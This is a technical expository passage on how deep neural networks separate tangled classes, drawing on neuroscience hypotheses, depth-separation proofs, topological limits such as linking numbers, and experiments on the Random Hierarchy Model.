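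The third idea is to use timing in place of labels. Images that reach the eye in quick succession usually show the same object, so the differences between them are usually changes that preserve identity. Suppose an A pattern slides around the ring. Its detectors become active one after another, and a learning rule could build the pooling stage by connecting units that are active in close succession to the same OR-like unit. DiCarlo and colleagues estimate that eye movements supply about 100 million examples of shifted images a year, and experiments that disrupted this continuity changed the tolerance of IT neurons in monkeys. The rule also needs a way to keep different objects apart, because a unit that always gives the same output would perfectly satisfy the goal of similarity over time.

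### The same job for every patch of cortex

In 2012, DiCarlo and colleagues developed these ideas into a more specific hypothesis called "cortically local subspace untangling". They proposed that the ventral stream, the chain of visual areas leading to IT, consists of many copies of one type of circuit. Each copy would contain about 40,000 neurons in a patch of cortex half a millimetre across, with about 10,000 inputs and as many outputs. Every patch would have the same task of making object identity easier to extract with a linear readout from its outputs than from its inputs.

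They compare the system to a car assembly line, where a worker fitting an engine doesn't need to know how to build the chassis. No patch in an early area receives enough of the image to identify a whole object, so most patches would only partly separate the classes. The three mechanisms would determine the details of each patch's processing: non-linear expansion and normalisation, tuning to common inputs, and learning from what stays stable over time.

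DiCarlo and colleagues argue for this design mainly because it saves resources. Learning from 10,000 inputs takes less experience and less wiring than learning from a million. One set of genetic instructions could serve for every patch, and the layers and connections of the cortex look broadly similar from place to place. These are reasons to expect repeated circuits, but they do not establish that the circuits share this goal, or that many partial improvements add up to recognition. DiCarlo and colleagues call the shared goal speculation, and they list a formal definition of local untangling and an algorithm that learns to do it as future work.

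DiCarlo and colleagues also assume that rapid recognition depends mainly on signals travelling forward from area to area. Others think feedback is central, with higher areas guiding how lower ones process weak or partly hidden evidence. DiCarlo and colleagues think the importance of feedback probably depends on the task, because IT carries usable object information within about 100 milliseconds, but searching a cluttered scene takes longer.

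### Reusing features

Bengio and colleagues argued for layers on the grounds of efficiency. Unlike a template in a kernel machine, one edge detector in a network can help recognize wheels, windows and letters, even though images of these objects are far apart in pixel space. The network can then use what it learns about edges from one kind of object to recognize the others.

Twenty features that can each be on or off can distinguish up to 2^20 (about a million) patterns, while twenty templates used one at a time can distinguish only twenty. Depth multiplies the ways features can be reused. Five fully connected layers of ten units each have 400 weights between them and 100,000 paths through them. A sixth layer of the same size adds 100 weights and multiplies the number of paths by ten.

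These counts describe how much a network can represent, but they are weak evidence that it will separate any particular classes. Many inputs share each weight, so the network can't assign an arbitrary output to each of the million patterns. Bengio and colleagues also argue that where a deep circuit needs far fewer parameters than a shallow one, it should need fewer examples too. It is an assumption that this argument applies to natural images, and that higher layers will contain more abstract features and disentangle the causes behind an image.

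### Training one layer at a time

For several years, the standard way to build such a hierarchy was to train it one layer at a time. Geoffrey Hinton's group introduced this method, greedy layerwise pretraining, in 2006, and Bengio's group and others soon followed:

1. Train one layer on unlabelled data, for example by having it encode each input in a form from which a decoder can reconstruct it.
2. Freeze the layer and use its outputs as the data for the next one.
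3. Repeat until the stack is deep enough, then train the whole network with labels, or give its top layer to a separate classifier.

In early experiments, pretraining with labels at every step did worse than pretraining without labels, but better than no pretraining. Bengio and colleagues report that stacking layers this way often improved classification and made features more invariant.

In image recognition, training all the layers together from labels soon replaced pretraining them one at a time on unlabelled data. In 2012, the convolutional network AlexNet, trained from labels in this way, cut the best error rate on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 26.1% to 15.3%. Pretraining on unlabelled data later returned on a much larger scale, especially in language models, but those models also train all their layers together.

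Layerwise training gave every layer its own goal, much as DiCarlo and colleagues imagine for each patch of cortex. Joint training requires only that the final output be correct, so the classes don't have to become steadily less tangled from layer to layer. An early layer can leave them tangled, or even tangle them further, as long as later layers can separate them.

### A hierarchy with fixed filters

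Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, built a hierarchy in which no filter is learned. Their scattering transform uses wavelets, small wave-like patterns at several sizes and orientations, and repeats three operations:

1. Slide each wavelet ψ across the image x and record how strongly it matches at each point, written x ⋆ ψ.
2. Take the absolute value of each result.
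3. Average over a window φ, so that small shifts make little difference.

The absolute value does the same work as the rectifier in the ring. The positive and negative parts of a wavelet cancel, so averaging its raw responses over the whole image always gives zero. After the absolute value, the average measures how much of that pattern the image contains. Averaging also erases where the responses occurred and how they were arranged. To recover some of this, a second layer applies wavelets to the absolute values before they are averaged:

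| | x ⋆ ψ₁ | ⋆ ψ₂ | ⋆ φ.

Bruna and Mallat give an example of two very different images with the same first-layer averages but different second-layer ones. A third layer added almost nothing in their tests.

They also proved that the transform changes only a little when an image is slightly stretched or bent. Complete invariance to such deformations would be harmful, because a handwritten 1 can be deformed into a 7. Small deformations become approximately linear movements in the new representation, so the images of one digit lie close to a flat space. With 40,000 training images, a flat space of 140 dimensions for each digit captured all but 2% of the squared length of the representations.

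This flatness made a simple classifier effective. It fits one flat space to each class and assigns a new image to the class whose space is nearest. The table compares its error rate on MNIST with those of an SVM and a learned convolutional network.

| Training images | SVM on pixels | Flat spaces on scattering | SVM on scattering | Learned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15.4% | 4.7% | 5.6% | 7.2% |
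| 5,000 | 4.0% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 60,000 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Most of the variation in MNIST comes from small shifts and changes in handwriting, which the transform handles. Photographs also vary in background, parts and internal structure. Even so, *Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering* (2013) found that two fixed scattering layers performed about as well on the Caltech object collections as two layers of a network trained on ImageNet.

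Matching a whole trained network was much harder. In *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (2019), Zarka, Thiry and colleagues tested fixed scattering with a learned classifier on ImageNet. The correct class was among the classifier's five best guesses 65.3% of the time, compared with 79.1% for AlexNet and 94.1% for the 152-layer ResNet-152. Adding one learned dictionary of features, and describing each image with only a few of its entries, raised accuracy above AlexNet's. The researchers attribute the gap between fixed scattering and trained networks to clutter and structural variation, which no fixed set of shifts and deformations describes.

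Other hybrids narrowed the gap further. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017) put a ten-layer learned network on top of fixed scattering and reached a top-five error of 11.4%, compared with 11.1% for the fully learned ResNet-18. *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* (2022) describes later versions that also adjust the scale, orientation and shape of the wavelets during training.

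The network in *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* matched ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with fixed spatial filters. It learned only how to combine the wavelet responses at each location. After each combination, it moved every value towards zero by a fixed amount and set the smallest to zero. For classes made of many Gaussian clusters, Zarka and colleagues proved that this shrinking step can greatly reduce the variation within each class while barely moving its mean, provided that a few large coefficients describe each cluster's centre. They did not prove this for real photographs. The result shows that a network can perform well without learning its spatial filters, but it still has to learn which combinations of features distinguish the classes.

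## Proofs and small tests of what depth, width and folding can undo

Bengio and LeCun argued that a shallow circuit can need exponentially more components than a deep one. A function of one variable is enough to prove this for networks of rectifiers. But depth alone may not help a network separate classes that surround or interlock with each other. Whether it can separate them depends on the width of its layers and the shape of its non-linearity.

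### Folding a line ten times

The tent map takes a number between 0 and 1. It doubles the number if it is below one half, and otherwise doubles its distance from 1:

m(x) = 2x for x ≤ ½, and m(x) = 2(1 − x) for x ≥ ½.

Two rectifier units compute the map m on the interval [0, 1], since m(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½). The map folds the interval at its midpoint, so that x and 1 − x land on the same point, and then stretches the result back to full length. Applying the map again folds the interval a second time, so 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 all end up at 0.4.

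Ten layers of two units each, or 20 hidden units in total, apply the map ten times. This folds the original line into 1,024 overlapping pieces, each stretched over the whole range from 0 to 1. A single threshold at ½ cuts every piece, so the class changes 1,024 times along the original line.

Units in a single hidden layer add pieces instead of multiplying them. Each rectifier contributes one bend, so n units give at most n + 1 straight pieces, and each piece can cross the threshold only once. Matching the 1,024 changes therefore takes at least 1,023 units. A Gaussian kernel machine needs at least 512 terms, because the sum of a constant and k Gaussians of equal width has at most 2k zeros.

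Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, extended this idea to more dimensions. They use "folding" to mean mapping separate regions of a space onto each other. Taking the absolute value of both coordinates folds a plane along both axes, so that its four quadrants coincide. Any boundary that a later layer draws in the folded plane then appears in all four quadrants of the original, like a pattern cut into folded paper. After this fold, a threshold of 1.7 on |x| + |y| also separates the disc from the ring, because the sum is at most 1.41 in the disc and at least 2 in the ring.

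To compare architectures, Montúfar and colleagues counted linear regions, the parts of the input space on which a network computes a single linear function. With two inputs, 20 rectifiers in one layer can produce at most 211 regions. They proved that, with suitable weights, five layers of four rectifiers produce at least 2,816. The folds create the extra regions by copying the same pattern many times, so the network cannot change one copy without changing the others. Montúfar and colleagues suggest that this rigidity may help deep networks generalise.

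Networks with typical weights have far fewer regions than the maximum possible. Hanin and Rolnick showed in 2019 that the number usually grows only polynomially with the number of units, as Beshkov (2025) notes in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*.

### How badly a shallow network must fail

A shallow network might still come close to the right answer without reproducing every change, as a straight line can when few data lie near the waves of a boundary. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, ruled this out for the repeated tent map, whose changes are evenly spaced. Wherever the shallow classifier gives one constant answer across many alternating intervals, it gets about half of them wrong. If the target has F intervals and the approximation has G, the approximation is wrong throughout at least

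½ (1 − 2G/F)

of the target's intervals. The ten-fold tent map has 1,025 intervals. A layer of 100 rectifiers has at most 102, so it gets at least 40% of the target's intervals entirely wrong, while random guessing would be wrong half the time.

For networks with several layers, Telgarsky proved that m rectifiers in l layers can divide a line into at most 2(2m/l)^l intervals. The number of layers is in the exponent and the number of units only in the base, so adding layers raises this limit much more than adding units. His main theorem states that, for every whole number k, there is a function that a network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes exactly, while any network with at most k layers and 2^k units has an average error of at least 1/64. For k = 20, the deep network has about 24,000 units, and a 20-layer network would need more than a million to get below that error. *From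 Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a version of the theorem in which the deep network's depth grows only as the square of the shallow network's depth.

The theorem resembles a 1986 result by Johan Håstad, who proved that shallow logic circuits need exponential size even to approximate parity. In both results, the hard function is very regular. Telgarsky also proved that a network of fixed size, deep or shallow, fails on most random labellings once there are enough points. Depth therefore reduces the network size needed for some patterns, but not for arbitrary ones.

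The repeated tent map changes extremely fast, but image classes may not. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, found an exponential gap between two and three layers for high-dimensional functions that change much more slowly. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) shows that proving such a gap for well-behaved functions at depth six or more would also prove a lower bound for threshold circuits, and a known barrier in complexity theory makes such bounds hard to prove.

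All these theorems concern what a network can represent with the right weights, but training may never find those weights. According to *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021), standard learning algorithms cannot learn Telgarsky's function even with a network deep enough to represent it.

### Straightening a bent path

Layers can also flatten a manifold without laying one part of it on another. Take three sides of a square, running from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then up to (1, 1) and back to (0, 1). The formula

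u = x + y + 2 max(0, y − x)

gives the distance travelled along this path. On the first two sides the rectifier outputs 0, and x + y is already the right distance. On the third side x decreases, and the rectifier adds just enough to keep u increasing at the same rate. The midpoints of the three sides get the values 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The path is now a straight line, and every position along it is still readable.

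In *Efficient Representation of Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep Networks*, Basri and Jacobs (2016) proved a general version of this. Their construction flattens a chain of flat segments exactly, using one extra hidden unit for each extra segment. It requires that, at each joint, a hyperplane can separate all the earlier segments from all the later ones. A rolled-up sheet doesn't meet this condition, so they divide it into several chains and use further layers to join the flattened pieces.

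This is a more exact form of the flattening that DiCarlo and Cox proposed, but it assumes we already know where the manifold bends. For points slightly off the chain, the error is usually a small multiple of their distance from it, but the error can grow without limit if a cutting hyperplane runs almost parallel to a segment. Basri and Jacobs left open whether training would find such a solution.

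### Why invertible layers cannot free the disc

The path can be straightened because it has two loose ends. A ring has no ends, and bending within the plane cannot get the disc out of it. Olah (2014), in the blog post *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, used this to derive a limit on narrow networks. He considered layers that multiply by a weight matrix, add a constant and apply the S-shaped function tanh to each coordinate. If such a layer has as many outputs as inputs and its matrix is invertible, it is a homeomorphism (a continuous map with a continuous inverse), so it can stretch and bend the space but cannot tear or fold it.

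Olah concluded that no such network can separate a disc from a surrounding ring if all its layers have only two units, regardless of depth. If every layer is invertible, the ring still surrounds the disc at the end, and no line can separate them. If some layer's matrix is not invertible, it squashes the plane onto a line or a point, and parts of the disc and the ring land in the same place. Adding a third unit makes separation possible. By the same reasoning, two interlocked solid rings in three dimensions require a fourth unit.

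A network can do fairly well without fully untangling the classes. Olah's two-unit network reached about 80% accuracy, and he suggested that networks that can't untangle the classes pull them apart and stretch the tangled part as thin as possible. He doubted that cat images completely surround dog images, but thought that higher-dimensional forms of linking might occur in real data.

### Counting pieces and holes layer by layer

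Olah's proof does not cover the rectifier, which is not invertible because it maps every negative number to 0. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of deep neural networks*, measured how networks with rectifiers and other activation functions change the shape of each class. They used Betti numbers, which count a shape's separate pieces, ring-like holes and enclosed hollows. A solid ring has one piece, one hole and no hollows.

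They built three artificial data sets: nine discs filling the holes of a larger disc, nine pairs of interlocked rings, and nine groups of nested spheres. They trained at least 30 networks for each combination of data set and architecture, to perfect accuracy on the training points and about 0.01% error on new ones. To count holes in a finite set of points, they joined nearby points into a graph and filled in groups of points that were only a few steps apart.

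Almost every network reduced each class to a single piece without holes. In one network with three units per layer, the number of pieces formed by five discs went 5, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1, 1 across layers 2 to 8. The count usually fell faster with rectifiers than with tanh. In exact arithmetic, tanh with invertible matrices could not change the count, but computers round values close to 1 to exactly 1, which merges points. Shallow networks made most of the changes in their last layers, while deeper ones spread them out more.

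Betti numbers describe each class separately, so they cannot show whether two classes are tangled. A ring has one piece and one hole whether or not another ring passes through it. The networks' outputs were also concentrated near 0 and 1, so each class had nearly collapsed to a point and had no visible holes. The falling Betti numbers are therefore better evidence of collapse than of untangling.

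How quickly the number of holes falls also depends on how they are counted. Methods based on distances between points respond to curvature and spacing as well as topology. Beshkov instead worked out which inputs a network maps to exactly the same output, and counted the holes that remain after gluing those inputs together. By this count, the shapes became simpler much more gradually than by the distance-based one. Beshkov also found that training reduced the total volume of the regions that a network lays on top of each other but tended to increase their number.

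### The linking number

Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, studied a quantity that does depend on how two classes are placed relative to each other. The linking number counts how many times one closed curve winds around another. To compute it, give each curve a direction and draw the shadows of both on a plane. Wherever the two shadows cross, write +1 if the upper strand has to turn anticlockwise to match the direction of the lower one, and −1 if it has to turn clockwise. Half the sum is the linking number. It is 0 for two rings lying side by side and 1 or −1 for two interlocked rings. An integral due to Gauss gives the same number:

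link(X, Y) = (1/4π) ∮∮ (x − y) · (dx × dy) / |x − y|³.

The integral varies continuously as the curves move, provided they don't touch each other. Its value is always a whole number, so it stays constant.

If a plane separates two curves, their linking number must be 0. Each curve can shrink to a point on its own side of the plane without meeting the other. This shrinking doesn't change the linking number, and two separate points have linking number 0. A network that separates two interlocked rings with a linear readout must therefore change their linking number.

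Ren and Lim proved that this is impossible for a plain network with three units in every layer, if its activation function is monotonic, meaning that it never switches between rising and falling. The rectifier and tanh are both monotonic. The proof checks each kind of step:

1. An invertible matrix preserves the linking number, except that a mirror reflection changes its sign.
2. A matrix that is not invertible squashes space along at least one direction. Suppose the two images did not touch. One ring could then slide along that direction without hitting the other, because two points that met would have had the same image from the start. Far enough away, a plane would separate the rings, so their linking number would be 0, which contradicts the assumption that they are interlocked. The squashed rings must therefore touch, and no later layer can separate two identical points.
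3. For a rising activation function σ, let every point x move in a straight line to σ(x). If one point has a smaller first coordinate than another, it keeps the smaller one until the very end of the movement, because σ never reverses their order. The same holds for the other coordinates, so the rings cannot collide on the way. They can only touch at the end, and then the classes have merged for good. A falling function adds only a reflection.

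The rings therefore stay linked or run into each other, no matter how many layers the network has. The same proof works for an m-dimensional and an n-dimensional closed surface in m + n + 1 dimensions. A point inside a circle is the case m = 0, n = 1, so the theorem extends Olah's result about the disc and the ring to rectifier networks.

### Escaping with a fold or an extra dimension

The third step fails for the absolute value, because 2 and −2 both move to 2, and points can swap order on the way. Ordinary rectifiers can produce this fold if the network has skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. Networks built this way are called residual networks, or ResNets. A block that computes 2 max(0, −x) then outputs

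x + 2 max(0, −x) = |x|.

For x = −3 this gives −3 + 6 = 3, and for x = 3 it gives 3 + 0 = 3.

Ren and Lim give a sequence of folds that unlinks the rings. Let ring X be the points (cos t, sin t, 0) and ring Y the points (0, 1 + cos s, sin s), so that Y passes through the centre of X.

1. Replace y with |y|. This lays one half of X on the other half, so X becomes an arc that runs through Y and back again. The two passes cancel, and the linking number is now 0.
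2. Replace y with 1 − y, which is only a reflection and a shift.
3. Take the absolute value of all three coordinates.

X now consists of the points (|cos t|, 1 − |sin t|, 0), and Y of the points (0, |cos s|, |sin s|). The sum y + z − x is at most 0 on X and at least 1 on Y, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them.

Some common activation functions can fold without skip connections. GELU, which many transformers use, dips slightly below zero before it rises, so it isn't monotonic. Attention layers let transformers combine information from different positions, and Ren and Lim constructed a small one whose output has a similar dip. Networks whose layers are all invertible by design, such as normalising flows, cannot unlink the rings at any depth.

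An extra dimension makes folding unnecessary. Because the rings don't touch, some continuous function equals 0 on one and 1 on the other. Hanin and Sellke proved in 2017 that rectifier networks with d + 1 units per layer can approximate any continuous function of d inputs on a bounded region. Four units per layer are therefore enough to separate the rings, while three are not. The rings stay linked within three-dimensional space, just as the disc stays surrounded by the ring when the plane bends into a bowl. *Origami in N dimensions* (2022) argues that feed-forward networks separate classes mainly by repeatedly bending the data into unoccupied dimensions. It also uses the word "folding", although bending a sheet of paper into a third dimension need not place any two points on top of each other.

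### Tests on rings and spheres

Ren and Lim trained networks with three units per layer to distinguish two thickened, interlocked rings. They used 6,000 points and kept a fifth for testing. At each depth, they trained 30 networks from different random starting weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Layers | Rectifier, mean | Rectifier, best | GELU, mean | GELU, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
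| 3 | 84.3 | 92.8 | 89.3 | 92.9 |
| 5 | 77.1 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| 8 | 63.1 | 92.6 | 91.1 | 100.0 |
| 12 | 57.7 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 100.0 |
| 16 | 53.5 | 91.4 | 72.8 | 92.6 |
| 20 | 50.3 | 54.4 | 52.8 | 90.1 |

No plain rectifier network exceeded 92.8%. In a separate comparison, residual networks with depths from three to eight averaged between 96.6% and 98.5%, and the best run at each depth reached 100%.

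The theorem rules out perfect accuracy for the plain rectifier networks, but it does not predict a ceiling near 93%, because a network can misclassify only a small region where the rings interlock and get everything else right. The theorem also does not explain why the average falls to 50% as layers are added. A deeper network can still represent what a shallower one does, so the decline comes from training. Training also limited the GELU networks. Their average stayed near 90% at depths where their best runs were perfect, which means many networks that could have unlinked the rings did not learn to.

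Ren and Lim also tracked the distance between the two curves through the layers of one network of each kind. In the rectifier network, the distance fell from 0.83 to 0.06 after one layer and to 0 after two, so the curves had met. From the same starting distance, it fell to 0.11 and then grew to 1.41 in the GELU network, and ended at 3.73 in the residual network. In a two-dimensional test with a disc and a ring, the first block of a residual network learned to approximate the absolute-value fold, and several runs from different starting weights learned similar folds.

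In higher dimensions, the advantage was less consistent. Two ordinary spherical surfaces can link in five dimensions, and Ren and Lim placed up to 50 such pairs in the same space. They trained 100 networks of each kind, each with five layers of five units. The table gives the best accuracy in per cent. Swish is another activation function with a dip.

| Linked pairs | Rectifier | Rectifier with skips | GELU | Swish |
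|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 97.0 |
| 2 | 98.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| 10 | 87.9 | 85.4 | 91.1 | 91.6 |
| 20 | 84.5 | 83.6 | 88.6 | 88.9 |
| 50 | 80.2 | 80.9 | 84.8 | 84.3 |

With one pair, the obstacle hurts a plain network very little, because the region it has to get wrong takes up a smaller share of a higher-dimensional space. With ten or more pairs, GELU and Swish led by about four points. Skip connections allow the same folds but gave no consistent advantage, so differences in what the networks can represent don't explain the result.

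Extra width also helped less in training than in theory. For ten pairs of linked spheres in seven dimensions, eight units per layer are enough in principle. Plain rectifier networks averaged 87.9% accuracy with seven units, 86.7% with eight, 95.4% with 14, 98.8% with 21 and 99.6% with 35. Training therefore needed layers three to five times as wide as the input to get close to a solution that exists with eight units.

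### Looking for links in photographs

Ren and Lim then looked for linked classes in CIFAR-10. They reduced each image from 3,072 numbers to three, using the directions in which the images vary most. After connecting neighbouring images of the same class into loops, they computed the linking numbers of loops from different classes. They repeated this 11 times with differently altered copies of the images. Deer and dog loops were linked in 91% of the runs, while frog and ship loops were linked in 18%. Of the 45 pairs of classes, 27 were linked in more than 70% of the runs.

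The tests used convolutional networks in which no layer had more numbers than the input image. Without skip connections, the best activation function with a dip beat the best monotonic one by 1.2 percentage points on deer versus dog (90.8% to 89.6%) and by 0.1 points on frog versus ship. With skip connections, the difference on deer versus dog disappeared, as the theory predicts. On bird versus deer, GELU led the rectifier by 6.5 points on the test images closest to a detected link and by 0.8 points on those furthest away. The closest group had only 31 images, so a 6.5-point lead is about two images.

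Across all 45 pairs, networks confused frequently linked classes about three times as often as rarely linked ones. Ren and Lim stress that this evidence is correlational. Deer and dogs look more alike than frogs and ships, which could explain both the links and the errors. However, linking predicted confusion slightly better than the average distance between images did (a correlation of 0.48 versus 0.41).

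The links may also come from the projection, since two loops that can be pulled apart in many dimensions can look interlocked in three. When Ren and Lim replaced their three directions with random ones, they found links in 31 to 43 of the 45 pairs, depending on the directions. Even frog and ship were linked in 11 of 20 random projections.

The theorem's condition on dimensions makes it hard to apply to whole photographs. An m-dimensional and an n-dimensional surface can have a linking number only in m + n + 1 dimensions. In more dimensions, one can slip past the other. Spigler and colleagues estimated the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 at about 35. Two classes of that dimension could link in 71 dimensions, but the images have 3,072, and most practical networks have layers far wider than 71 units. Linking is more likely to matter where a network forces its representation through a few units,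 as in the narrow middle layer of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Ren and Lim proved that such a network cannot separate linked classes if the classes fill a space with no more dimensions than the middle layer has units and the network's activation functions are monotonic.

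## Artificial tasks with a known hierarchy

The networks trained on linked rings often failed to learn solutions they could represent. To find out when layers help with learning, researchers need a task whose hierarchy they know exactly, so that they can measure how many examples a network needs and check what each layer has learned. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) built a family of such tasks, the Random Hierarchy Model, in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*.

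### A label rewritten three times

The model generates each input from its label, much as a grammar generates a sentence. In an example with eight classes and eight symbols at every level below them, each class has a list of eight pairs of symbols that can stand for it, and each symbol has a list of eight pairs from the level below. To make an input, the model picks one of the class's pairs at random, replaces each symbol in it with a pair from that symbol's list, and then does the same for the resulting four symbols. The network receives only the final string of eight symbols and, during training, the label.

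Pairs on the same list are synonyms, because swapping one for another never changes the label. Cagnetta and colleagues draw the lists at random once for each task. No pair appears on two lists at the same level, so the string determines the label.

In general, a task has n_c classes and L rounds of rewriting. Each round replaces a symbol with s symbols from a vocabulary of v, chosen from m synonyms. The final string has d = s^L symbols. The first round offers m choices, the second offers m for each of s symbols, the third m for each of s² symbols, and so on. The number of different inputs per class is therefore

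m × m^s × m^(s²) × … = m^(1 + s + s² + … + s^(L−1)) = m^((d−1)/(s−1)),

and the whole data set has n_c times as many. With s = 2, L = 3 and n_c = m = v = 8, that makes 8 × 8⁷, or about 16.8 million. This is also the number of strings that eight symbols can form in eight positions, so every possible string belongs to some class. The data do not lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, and the label depends on all eight positions.

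Smoothness does not help much either. The 64 possible pairs of symbols fall into eight lists of eight synonyms. Changing one symbol in a pair produces one of that pair's seven synonyms with probability 7/63, or 1/9. Otherwise the symbol above changes too, and the same probability applies at the next level. Averaged over random lists, changing a single symbol therefore changes the label with probability (8/9)³, about 70%. A string's closest neighbours usually belong to other classes, as they always do in parity.

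A linear layer cannot generally map synonyms to the same output. If each symbol is coded as eight numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0, a linear unit that takes one pair of symbols as input has 16 weights, which would have to satisfy 56 equations to give all synonyms the same output. A non-linear layer can map the synonyms to the same point, which is also a form of collapse.

### How many examples the networks needed

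Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks of different depths on these tasks. Networks with one hidden layer needed a fixed share of all possible inputs just to reduce their error to 70% of the error from guessing. That number of inputs grows exponentially with the length of the string, which is an instance of the curse of dimensionality.

Convolutional networks with L + 1 layers did far better. Their error stayed high as the training set grew, then dropped sharply. The number of examples at which it fell below a tenth of the guessing error closely followed the law

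P* ≈ n_c m^L,

whatever the size of the vocabulary. The table applies it to the example with eight classes, symbols and synonyms.

| Rounds of rewriting | Length of string | Possible inputs | Predicted examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 281 trillion | 32,768 |

The law becomes exact only as m grows large, so 4,096 examples is an estimate. A training set of that size contains only one in 4,096 of the possible inputs, so few that only about 1.4% of new strings differ from a training example by a single symbol. The network therefore can't be copying labels from near neighbours.

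These networks had the grouping of symbols built in, since each filter read exactly one group of s symbols. Deep fully connected networks, which lack this built-in grouping, needed roughly 2^L times as many examples for s = 2. For three rounds of rewriting (L = 3), this factor is about eight, which is small compared with the gap between deep and shallow networks.

Deep networks also needed feature learning, in which training changes the hidden layers substantially. A very wide network can often fit its training data by changing each weight only slightly. Its hidden layers then barely change, and training mostly recombines the features present at random initialization. This is called lazy training, and in the limit of infinite width it makes the network a kernel machine with a fixed kernel. Cagnetta and colleagues avoided it in their main experiments by scaling down the output of the last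 layer, which forces the hidden layers to change.

Networks with the same matched architecture, trained in the lazy regime, did not approach zero error even when the training set held nearly all possible inputs. With few examples, they did about as well as the other networks, because their kernel can also use correlations between small groups of symbols and the label. But they could not build the higher levels from these groups.

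### Measuring whether a layer ignores synonyms

To see how the successful networks solved the task, Cagnetta and colleagues defined the synonymic sensitivity of a layer. Let f(x) be the layer's representation of a string x, let x′ be the same string with every group at one level of the hierarchy replaced by a random synonym, and let y be an unrelated string. The sensitivity is

S = average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² / average of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖².

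The value is near 1 when swapping synonyms changes the layer's representation about as much as swapping the whole string, and 0 when swapping synonyms doesn't change it.

The second layer's sensitivity to bottom-level synonyms fell from high to low as the training set grew. The drop came at different training set sizes for tasks with different vocabularies and depths, but the curves coincided once the researchers divided the size by n_c m^L. So the networks learned to ignore synonyms at the same training set size at which they learned the task.

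In the example with three rounds and eight synonyms, the networks learned the synonyms of all levels at about the same training-set size, but the levels appeared in order through the layers. The second layer was insensitive to synonym swaps at the bottom level, the third was also insensitive to swaps one level up, and so on. In this task, the classes therefore come together step by step through the layers, as Bengio and DiCarlo had proposed, but by collapse rather than by the flattening that DiCarlo and Cox preferred.

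### Finding synonyms by counting

The labels don't directly show which pairs are synonyms, but a learner can find out by counting how many of the training strings that begin with each pair belong to each class. The choice between synonyms affects nothing higher up in the hierarchy, so with unlimited data all synonyms give the same class frequencies.

Pairs that are not synonyms usually give different frequencies, because the lists are random. Each class has eight pairs on its list, so on average a given symbol comes first in one of them. By chance, it comes first in two or three pairs for some classes and in none for about a third of the classes. The symbol is therefore a weak clue to the class, and so are the pairs that stand for it.

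The law follows from comparing the size of this clue with the noise in a finite sample:

1. From one class, three successive choices among eight synonyms lead to the opening pair. That makes 512 paths to 64 possible pairs, or eight paths per pair on average. A random count with a mean of 8 typically varies by √8, which is 35% of the mean. This is the signal.
2. There are 8 × 64 = 512 combinations of class and opening pair, so a training set of P strings has about P/512 examples of each. Sampling makes each count vary by about its square root. For P = 4,096 the average count is 8, and the noise is also 35%.
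3. With fewer examples the noise hides the differences between pairs, and with more examples they stand out.

In general, the signal is √(mv/m^L) and the noise is √(n_c mv/P), so they are equal when P = n_c m^L. This estimate treats the paths as independent, but a fuller calculation by Cagnetta and colleagues gives the same law when m and n_c are large.

They also showed that gradient descent can use this signal. In a simplified network that reads a single group of symbols, the first training step changes the response to each group by an amount that depends only on that group's class counts. With enough examples, synonyms therefore get nearly the same response. Once the network replaces each bottom group with the symbol it stands for, the string is shorter and has one fewer level, and finding the next set of synonyms takes fewer examples.

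The law describes ordinary training, and other methods can learn from fewer examples. Cagnetta and colleagues found that an algorithm alternating gradient steps with explicit clustering needs about √n_c × m^L examples, roughly 1,450 in the example. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) proves that a related algorithm recovers the hierarchy. This algorithm clusters groups of symbols by their context and uses the clusters as the symbols of the next level.

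### A proof for layer-by-layer training

For a full deep network, the law still rested on experiments and a partly heuristic argument. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, proved that an L-layer convolutional network can learn the task from about m^L examples, apart from factors that grow more slowly. Their method trains one layer at a time, from the bottom up:

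1. Take the first group of s symbols in each string, pass it through a fixed non-linear transformation, and train one layer of weights to predict the class from this group alone.
2. The layer's output then approximates the probability of each class given the group. Synonyms get nearly identical outputs, and other groups get different ones.
3. Apply the same weights to every group in the string. This gives a string that is s times shorter, with the outputs as its new symbols. Repeat until one group is left, which determines the label.

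Each stage is a standard regression problem with a single best solution, which gradient descent reliably finds. The fixed transformation keeps similar outputs close together and makes dissimilar ones nearly perpendicular, so small errors don't build up from layer to layer. The bottom stage needs the most examples because its groups are furthest from the label and have the weakest correlation with it.

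Ren and colleagues trace the success of this method to three conditions:

- The label correlates with the lower-level parts.
- The signal from the label is clean, so that a lower layer does not overfit to parts of the task that belong to higher layers.
- The lower-level features are at least weakly identifiable, so that a layer that fits the signal also learns features that later layers can reuse.

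They present these conditions as sufficient for layer-by-layer learning, and do not claim that they are necessary.

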